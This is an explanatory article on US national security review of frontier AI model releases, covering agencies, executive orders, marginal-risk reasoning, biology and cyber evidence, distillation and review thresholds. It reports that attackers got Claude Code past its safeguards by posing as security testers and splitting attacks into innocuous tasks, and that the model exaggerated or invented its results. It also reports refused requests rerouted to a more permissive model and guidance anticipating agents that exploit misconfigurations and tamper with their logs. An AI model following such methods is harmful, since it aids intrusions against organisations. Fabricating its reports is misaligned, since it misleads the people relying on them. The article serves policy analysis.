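# National security review of advanced AI model releases and government visibility into deployment

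## Forms of release, the agencies involved and how review began

In a national security review of an AI model release, government officials examine a highly capable model, usually before its developer offers it to the public, to learn whether it could help someone break into computer networks, make a biological or chemical weapon or do comparable damage. The reviews cover frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Most of their developers are American companies. Review is formally voluntary in the United States, but in practice officials also influence which organisations receive a new model first. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the administration had required Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to suspend access to a model.

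The subject also includes government visibility, meaning what officials can learn about a model's abilities, safeguards, users and incidents, and about its use inside the company that built it. Evidence on the subject is uneven. Presidential orders are public in full, but the technical threshold in the main US order is classified, and most accounts of how officials and executives bargained over that order rely on unnamed sources.

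### What the developer can still control

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of the file can run the model. A release is any step that lets people outside the developer use the model. The developer can either give out the file or only let people send requests to the model. This choice determines how much the developer, or a government pressuring it, can do once a problem is discovered.

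| Form | Who can use the model | Can the developer monitor use? | Can it change the model? | Can it withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment (before or without release) | The developer's own staff and software | Yes, if it has built the monitoring | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted partners | A few chosen organisations | Usually, through their accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Public access through the developer's servers | Anyone who signs up | Yes, within limits | Yes | Yes |
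| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | No | Only by issuing a new version, which nobody has to adopt | No |

A company that deploys a model only internally keeps the weights in-house, but it still has to work to control the model. In October 2026, three US agencies issued voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to the National Law Review (2026), the agencies advised developers to keep agents away from the logs that record their behaviour, to build ways of stopping the agents quickly, and to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations.

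In a release to trusted partners, the developer typically keeps the model on machines it controls and gives accounts to a short list of organisations, often so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic took this route with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Gold and Holmes reported in *White House postpones executive order on AI* (2026) that the company gave access to a tightly controlled consortium through a programme called Project Glasswing and did not offer the model to the public. A developer can close a partner's account at any time but cannot take back what the partner has already learned, which may include many software flaws if the model is good at finding them.

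Public access through the developer's servers works the same way at a much larger scale. Users type into an app or connect a program to the developer's interface. Because the model runs on its servers, the developer can log requests, add filters, retrain the model, ban accounts or shut the model off. But no company can read every conversation, and a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block) may look like ordinary use.

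Open weights remove all of this, because people who have downloaded the file can run it out of the developer's sight and train away its refusals. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way on June 16, 2026, and the US government's testing centre has assessed it, according to the centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. If officials find a danger through such an assessment, they can warn people about it, but they cannot ask the developer to pull the model back, as they can when it runs only on the developer's machines. The case for review before release is therefore strongest for open weights, because their release is the hardest to undo.

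### The agencies and what each does

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the current US review process. Under the order, the NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, when a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model", the category that triggers review.

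The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the civilian cyber defence agency. It works with the NSA and the Treasury to design the test and the voluntary framework for developers. It is also responsible for getting defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, to federal agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks.

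The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates federal cyber policy from the White House. Under the order, it has no tests to run, but the other agencies must consult it at each stage. Its work continues after a model exists and companies have begun to learn what it can do. On December 2, 2026, the office issued a joint statement with the NSA and CISA, which The Paypers covered in *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies confirmed that US developers had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They had assessed the matter with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the affected systems.

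The Treasury's part is harder to explain. It leads a clearinghouse, a voluntary body in which government, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards body, would normally lead such work. One industry source told Axios that the Treasury's expertise in the area was unclear (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein, suggests that the reason may be the large role Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken in White House AI policy. Banks also worry about AI that finds software vulnerabilities, as Binkley described in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026). That gives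 the Treasury a reason to be interested, but it doesn't give the department a staff of testers. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury requested no money specifically for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the government body that AI companies deal with most directly. It signs voluntary testing agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and studies foreign models. Under Executive Order 14409, however, the NSA makes the formal decision, and the order does not mention CAISI. CAISI's only route into the process is through the Secretary of Commerce, whom agencies must consult and who acts through NIST's director.

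CAISI also has no permanent basis in statute, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and its leadership has changed repeatedly this year. The administration pushed out one director, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and Financial Express reported in *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) that the Commerce official who oversees the centre had taken over as acting director. On October 12 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed the report.

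The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the closest foreign counterpart. It tests frontier models for the British government but cannot delay a release, and it relies on developers for access. Axios' industry source said it was an open question whether a company that shared a model with the US government for up to 90 days could, during that time, also share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

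US documents from late 2026 use different terms because Executive Order 14434 requires the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned that this could cause confusion, because researchers use "superintelligence" to mean an AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task. The order does not claim that any system can do this. Its definition of SI, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers the technologies that US law already calls artificial intelligence, so an "SI model" in a federal document is an AI model.

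Several offices have been renamed to reflect the change of term. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office without changing existing programmes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The testing agreements that the centre signed in 2026 still use the name CAISI.

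### From a reporting duty to voluntary agreements

Federal review began on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order drew on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It required companies whose systems passed a set threshold to give the government their safety test results before public release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). The companies did not have to wait for approval. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

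Testing by government staff had a separate basis, and it continued. The Biden administration had set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023, and in 2024 the institute made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major new models "prior to and following their public release". The Congressional Research Service points to two weaknesses: the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they left out the other frontier developers.

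In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation imposed in the name of national security, but the core work of evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical risks continued much as before. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House describes the AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a call to remove onerous regulations, but the plan also put CAISI in charge of national security assessments of AI models.

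Claude Mythos Preview changed the politics. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic described the model as able to exploit software vulnerabilities at an unprecedented pace and limited access because it feared that attackers could use the model against critical infrastructure. Gold and Holmes date the administration's turn away from a hands-off approach to this moment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber then added to the concern in Washington, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

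On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Specialists from across government could take part through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, which brought the number of companies to five. Tom's Hardware described these five as all the major US frontier labs, although they do not include Meta.

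The agreements came a day after press reports that the White House was considering an executive order requiring review. Just over two weeks later, Gold and Holmes looked for the announcement on the Commerce Department's website and found it was gone.

### The order Trump declined to sign

The White House drafted a voluntary order and invited the heads of leading AI companies to watch Trump sign it on the afternoon of May 21. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Trump said publicly that he did not want to get in the way of the United States' lead over China and everyone else in AI.

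The rest of this account comes from unnamed sources, who agree on the main points. David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI and crypto czar in March, spoke to Trump shortly before the signing, as did Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Sacks reportedly raised the concern that a voluntary review could become licensing in all but name. Industry was divided. OpenAI supported the order, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. The president's coalition was also divided, since Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures had urged him days earlier to make testing mandatory.

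Much of the negotiation had been over how long the government would have with a model. The draft that Politico published allowed up to 90 days with a covered model. Two sources told CNN's Gold and Holmes that some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. According to Broadband Breakfast, The New York Times gave a range of 14 to 90 days for developers to hand models over. The 14-day figure looks more like the companies' bargaining position than a minimum drafted by officials, but the reporting does not confirm this.

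Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favoured the order, conceded that a company that took part in a three-month review would ship later than a rival that did not. They also doubted whether CAISI had the staff to keep up, and cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, who had counted six model releases within one three-month span. At 90 days each, most of those six would have been in review at the same time. The review window is meant to let defenders find and patch weaknesses before a model that can exploit them is widely available. None of the published accounts explains how long that takes, so there is little analysis that outsiders can check to support either 14 days or 90.

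### What Trump signed on June 2

Twelve days later Trump signed a revised version in private. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) compared it with the May draft and found two notable differences. The window had shrunk from 90 days to 30, and consultation with NIST now ran through the Secretary of Commerce instead of directly through NIST's director. Defense One described the result as lighter oversight than the draft and listed the order's ban on mandatory licensing among the features of the new version. However, the draft already contained that clause, which Frazier and Rozenshtein quote in full. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay and that Trump had then signed "practically the same document". The two texts support Cooksey's account better than Defense One's.

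The order's section on model releases begins with designation. While a model is still in development, its developer can ask the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model, and officials decide using a classified benchmark of cyber capability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The government and the developer then jointly choose trusted partners to receive the model early, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure. Developers "would be able to" take each of these steps, but the section doesn't require any of them.

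The order counts the 30 days back from the date on which the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Many summaries get this slightly wrong. Defense One, for instance, says the government receives models 30 days before the public does. The May draft also counted back from release to partners, and The Washington Times (2026) noted that its 90-day preview came before that release. If a company planned to give a covered model to a group of banks and utilities on September 1, the government's access could begin on August 2 at the earliest. The public would get the model later, and the order sets no interval between the partner and public releases. A company that follows the whole sequence may therefore wait much longer than 30 days before a general launch, depending on how long the partners need.

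The order left agencies to work out most of the detail by August 1. It defines a covered frontier model only by reference to advanced cyber capabilities, and it provides no new funding. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

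## Weighing misuse and strategic risk

The June order makes cyber ability the only trigger for review, but officials who advise on a release must consider more than cyberattacks. They need to estimate misuse risk, the harm people could do with the model by breaking into computer systems or making a biological or chemical weapon. They also have to consider strategic risk, the effect of the decision on the balance of power between the United States and its rivals. Releasing a model can hurt the United States if an adversary uses it, steals it or copies its abilities. Withholding it can also hurt the country if American developers lose their lead and other countries come to depend on Chinese models.

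### What a release adds

Attackers already have search engines, hacking tools and older AI models. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. In its simplest form:

marginal risk = attempts × (success rate with the new model − success rate with the best alternative) × harm per success

Suppose that attackers make 200 attempts a year at some kind of attack. All the numbers in this example are invented.

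| What attackers can use | Success rate | Successes in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 4 |
| AI models already public | 4% | 8 |
| The new model | 5% | 10 |

The release adds two successful attacks a year. A comparison with a world without AI would give six, but four of those will happen even if the agency blocks the release, because attackers will use the models that are already public.

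The formula holds the number of attempts fixed, which may be wrong. A model that makes attacks cheaper could draw in people who would not have tried before. If attempts rose from 200 to 300 in this example, the release would add seven successes, raising the total from eight to 15.

Users who can't get help from one model do turn to another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a reseller platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. When Claude began refusing some of the virologists' requests, the platform's developers built a way to send those requests to a competitor's more permissive model.

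Measuring the best alternative is harder than defining it. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open-weight models still don't compare them systematically with existing tools. OpenAI did attempt the comparison for its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) judged the model's marginal biological and cyber risk to be small, but called the estimate noisy. The ranking of gpt-oss against other models varied from test to test. The paper also compared models only on test scores, although a model that is easier to retrain or run might be more useful to an attacker than another with the same scores.

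### Which baseline to use

The dispute over marginal risk is mostly about what to compare a model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which one they use.

The second comparison is the right one for a decision about a single release, because it shows what blocking the model would change. The comparison with no AI is better for deciding how much to spend on defence, or whether the whole industry needs stricter rules. It also shows the combined effect of a long series of approvals. Suppose five more models follow the one in the example, each raising the success rate by one percentage point. Each reviewer would find two added successes a year and might reasonably approve the release. After all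 five releases, attackers would succeed 20 times a year, compared with four without AI.

A developer could exploit this by releasing improvements in smaller steps, as the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* points out. The post adds that the increases multiply across companies, so ten developers that each add 1% to the risk in a month together add about 10%. OpenAI's gpt-oss study assessed that model favourably, but it gives a similar warning about successive open-weight releases and recommends considering absolute risk as well.

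Comparing a model with a competitor's creates a further problem when the company making the comparison benefits from the result. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that the safety policies of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to such comparisons in some form. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies at the time let them relax their safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The argument is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable model is available without them.

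Williams and colleagues accept that this sounds reasonable but doubt that companies can apply it safely. A company rarely knows enough about a competitor's model to judge its abilities or safeguards. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so a second model without safeguards adds to them even if it can do nothing new. One careless developer could also give all the others a reason to relax their safeguards at the same time. Williams and colleagues observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

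A government tester such as CAISI is better placed to make the comparison because it can examine models from several companies. But it should keep a fixed baseline alongside the moving one, with a limit on total risk that doesn't rise each time someone releases a better model.

### An experiment with novices in a laboratory

The most direct public evidence on success rates in biology comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use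 the internet with AI tools blocked.

Participants worked alone on tasks that together model the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Staff assessing the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

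Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small (P = 0.759). The AI group made somewhat more progress toward completing the core tasks. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers later pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

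That interval is too wide to support a firm conclusion. In the invented example, attackers without AI succeed four times in 200 attempts. If the trial's ratio applied to whole attacks, which it may not, the interval would imply between about three and ten successes with AI. The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore decent evidence that those models did not give novices a very large benefit, but weak evidence that they gave none.

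The trial also compares AI with no AI. It wasn't designed to measure how much better a new model is than the previous one, which a reviewer needs to know when deciding whether to hold the new model back.

The models are also old now. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only partway through. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so the trial tested what the models could do rather than what ordinary customers could get from them. But few participants were skilled at using them. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

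Trained scientists may be a bigger worry than novices. In September 2026, Anthropic said its evaluations had clearly shown that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it could no longer rule this out for its current models. It described five cases of working researchers whose projects could support weapons development, including one who redesigned toxins for a national programme and asked Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm. In a case involving avian influenza, its classifiers restricted the researcher to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that these gave mainly clerical help. The cases show that capable people want such assistance, but they don't provide a success rate to use in the formula.

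### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The evidence on cyberattacks includes a real operation, though the main source is the company that supplied the model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, used its coding agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025. It confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, although some retellings describe 30 breaches.

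The operators built a framework that broke each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Each job looked legitimate on its own. They told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the data it extracted. Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence described in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It also found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its claims.

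Those percentages leave out a lot of human effort. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the framework, which people did. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were off-the-shelf. He also objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's computers, that let other organisations check whether they were victims too. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, made the same criticism and suggested that Claude's fabrications might explain why so few intrusions succeeded. Klein replied that Anthropic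 had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model, and wondered whether they wanted to be seen. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attack methods, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". Its entry otherwise follows Anthropic's account closely, so it adds little independent confirmation.

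The most important objection for a release decision came from Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA. She said that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. Anthropic didn't answer this question of marginal risk in its report. A handful of successes in 30 attempts is hard to interpret without knowing how a human team would have done against the same targets.

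The campaign is better evidence about the number of attempts. If a few people with a model can do the work of ten, the same hackers can attack more organisations even if their success rate doesn't improve. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) read the episode similarly in *Sovereign by necessity?*. They point out that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and argue that AI doesn't yet create access where basic security is sound.

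Anthropic has since reported that the method has spread to every class of attacker it investigates. One espionage group, which it links to Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations and used agents that rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that high-risk users differed from others more in how they organised AI agents than in technical skill. The company selected the September cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such attacks are.

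None of the malicious cyber activity in that report involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The company attributes this to their stronger safeguards. But attackers may have found the older models good enough, in which case holding back the newest model would prevent fewer attacks than its abilities suggest.

### How rivals could benefit from a model

An adversary can benefit from a model without stealing it. Anthropic blocks users in some countries, but many hide their location. One user in China presented himself as a defence intelligence writer and had Claude help draft briefings for senior officials on foreign microwave weapons. Review before release won't stop this kind of use if the public version can do the same work.

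Theft of the weights is more serious. The developer would lose control as completely as in an open-weight release, and might not know it. A model can be stolen before its release or while the company is using it only internally, so delaying release offers little protection compared with better security at the company. Review can even make the problem worse. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could create a target for malicious actors.

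Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. It is a normal way to make cheaper models, but a competitor can also use it without permission to copy abilities that were expensive to develop. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest unauthorized distillation campaign it has measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Each request included an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, and Alibaba used the results to help train its Qwen models. According to Anthropic, the copying also passes on dangerous abilities without the safeguards, even when the harvested exchanges contain little about biology or hacking.

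This complicates the marginal-risk calculation, because a public release adds harm through its own users and can also improve rival models, including open-weight ones. Limited access seems to help, since Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had not offered to the public. It also reported that Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, gave up trying to copy the cyber abilities of the public model Fable because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. Outsiders can't verify most of these claims, and Anthropic is accusing its own competitors.

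### The government's interest in using the same models

The officials weighing these dangers work for agencies that want to use the models themselves. On June 5, 2026, three days after his order on model review, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It instructs the military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". It also gives them 120 days to update their purchasing rules and close the gap between what the public and their own staff can use.

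The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

Officials relied on a developer's power to withdraw a publicly released model when they made Anthropic suspend access, but the government does not want developers to have that power over its own systems. If a company found a serious fault in a model, it could fix the public version at once but would need approval to change the version the military uses.

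Other parts of the memorandum deal with theft and distillation. Agencies are to offer willing companies threat intelligence, joint security exercises, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centres. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described the memorandum as an attempt both to speed up adoption and to guard against foreign theft. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) saw the memorandum, which replaced a Biden-era one, as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) was harsher, saying that the document only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

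The memorandum also changes agencies' incentives to avoid delay. If they can use a model while the public waits, a long review harms them less than it harms the developer or its customers. The NSA, whose director decides which models the order covers, is among the agencies that could use them.

### Arguments for delay and for speed

The best argument for delay is that releasing a model too early is harder to correct than releasing it too late. A developer can release a withheld model next month, but it can't take back what attackers have learned from a released model or the copies that rivals have trained. Extra time also lets defenders use the model first.

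*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theory study, suggests what happens without that lead. It simulates a contest between an attacker and a defender who always receive the same model at the same time. As that model improves from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's overall score barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. Better AI makes both sides faster, but the attacker also reaches the damaging stage sooner. The exact figures depend on the study's estimates of what each model can do, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their size.

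A delay does little by itself, however. In the invented example, the new model adds two successful attacks a year, so a three-month delay prevents half an attack on average. The benefit lasts only if defenders use those months to fix weaknesses that would otherwise remain open. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. The difficulty is greater in biology, because nothing equivalent to a software patch can be issued for the human immune system in 30 days. A delay there is useful mainly if the developer uses it to improve the model's safeguards. If a competitor releases an equally capable model in the meantime, most of the benefit disappears.

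People who favour speed argue that restrictions weaken the side they are meant to protect. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American releases and exports could slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. After the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June left foreign businesses and governments without access, Woodward and Rogoyski recommended that smaller states keep open-weight models as a hedge. Chinese companies now lead in releasing such models, and a customer who switches to one is beyond the reach of American safeguards and monitoring. In its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic makes the related argument that the abilities that helped the attackers are also crucial for defence. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the attack.

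But a quick public release can also shorten the American lead. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described all targeted publicly available models. Defenders can benefit without a public release, since they can receive the model early as trusted partners. The case for speed is strongest when attackers can already get similar abilities elsewhere, because a delay then costs American companies sales and prevents very little harm. It is much weaker for a model that can find serious, unrepaired flaws in widely used software.

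## Deciding which models need review

Testing a model closely takes time and scarce staff, so a government needs a rule for choosing which models to test. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says that dangerous models ship without evaluation if the rule is too narrow, and that the work exhausts the few people who can do it if the rule is too broad.

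A government can select models for review based on the computation used to train them, their performance in tests, the size of the company developing them or their intended use.

| Basis for selection | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could fall outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large, expensive training runs, even before they finish | Small models with dangerous skills | Stop just under the line, or add abilities through cheap later training |
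| Measured capability | Any model that does well on the test, however the developer made it | Dangers that the test does not cover | Submit a weak version and improve it after release |
| Developer's size | Companies that can afford the largest models | Capable models from small companies | Move the model to a small company, if the rule ignores common ownership |
| Intended use | Products sold for risky work such as hacking | General-purpose models that people misuse | Describe the product as general-purpose |

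### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For the kind of model behind most chatbots, a common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, so the estimate counts only the weights used, called "active" parameters.

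Take a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra legal duties. The hypothetical model is 20% over that threshold but far below the 10²⁶ operations at which President Biden's rescinded order required companies to report. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft federal bill, also uses 10²⁶, according to policy consultant De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026).

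Compute is attractive to regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts and because large runs need expensive hardware. But as De Mooy argues, compute is a way to screen models and doesn't define how risky they are. A developer that wanted to stay under the EU's threshold could train the hypothetical model on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. That would reduce its training compute to 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations and probably make the model only slightly weaker. The European Commission can partly remedy this by designating a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users.

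A fixed threshold also covers fewer capable models as training methods improve. If a better method halved the computation needed for the same abilities, a developer could match the hypothetical model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

### Dangerous models with little training compute

Distillation can greatly widen the gap between a model's compute and its danger. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model writes 2 trillion tokens of text, much of it worked solutions to hacking problems, and the developer trains a 10-billion-parameter model on that text. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the original total. Writing the text takes two operations per parameter per token, or another 4 × 10²³. Even a regulator who counted both would get 5.2 × 10²³, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

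The small model would know less in general, but it could come close to the large model on the tasks covered in its training text. Its training compute total would not include the computation that gave the large model those skills. The developer also doesn't have to own the large model, as the distillation campaigns that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba suggest.

Users can also get more out of a model by spending more computation when they run it. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model uses 100,000 tokens each time it tries to break into a particular program, and succeeds 1% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

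1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The attacker can easily see which attempt worked. All 100 attempts together take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, one six-millionth of the 1.2 × 10²⁵ used to train the model. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so repeating them would usually help less than if they were independent. But the training compute is the same whether the attacker tries once or 100 times.

### Company size and intended use

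California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, places its heaviest duties on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The revenue condition spares start-ups and university laboratories. Counting affiliates makes it harder for a large company to avoid the rule through a subsidiary.

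Revenue is a poor guide to what a company's next model can do. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, one of a wave of Chinese models that rivalled leading American ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. A young company may also have a capable model for months before its revenue grows.

Intended use works best as a criterion for specialised products. The EU's AI Act uses it in a separate set of rules, which treat a system as high-risk if it is meant for certain tasks, such as screening job applicants. It works badly for frontier models, because the developer may not intend the dangerous use or even know about it. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes the hacking potential of Claude Mythos as unintended, and the GTG-1002 hackers ran their espionage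 campaign with an ordinary coding agent.

Biden's order set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. This could cover a specialised biology model that the general threshold would miss, but it would not apply to a chatbot that had learned virology from textbooks.

### Measured capability

A capability test avoids many of these problems, because a model that can break into networks will do well on a good hacking test no matter how much computation went into it or who made it. But De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the model will face review, and a test of the finished model comes too late for that.

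The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. The model in the example above succeeds 1% of the time with one attempt, but may succeed 63% of the time with 100. Nguyen argues that tools matter too, because a model that looks unremarkable on its own could become a potent cyber weapon inside an automated system with access to real networks. He would therefore apply the designation to the whole system, including its data and the software around the model. De Mooy argues that a serious framework would also have to examine how several models work together.

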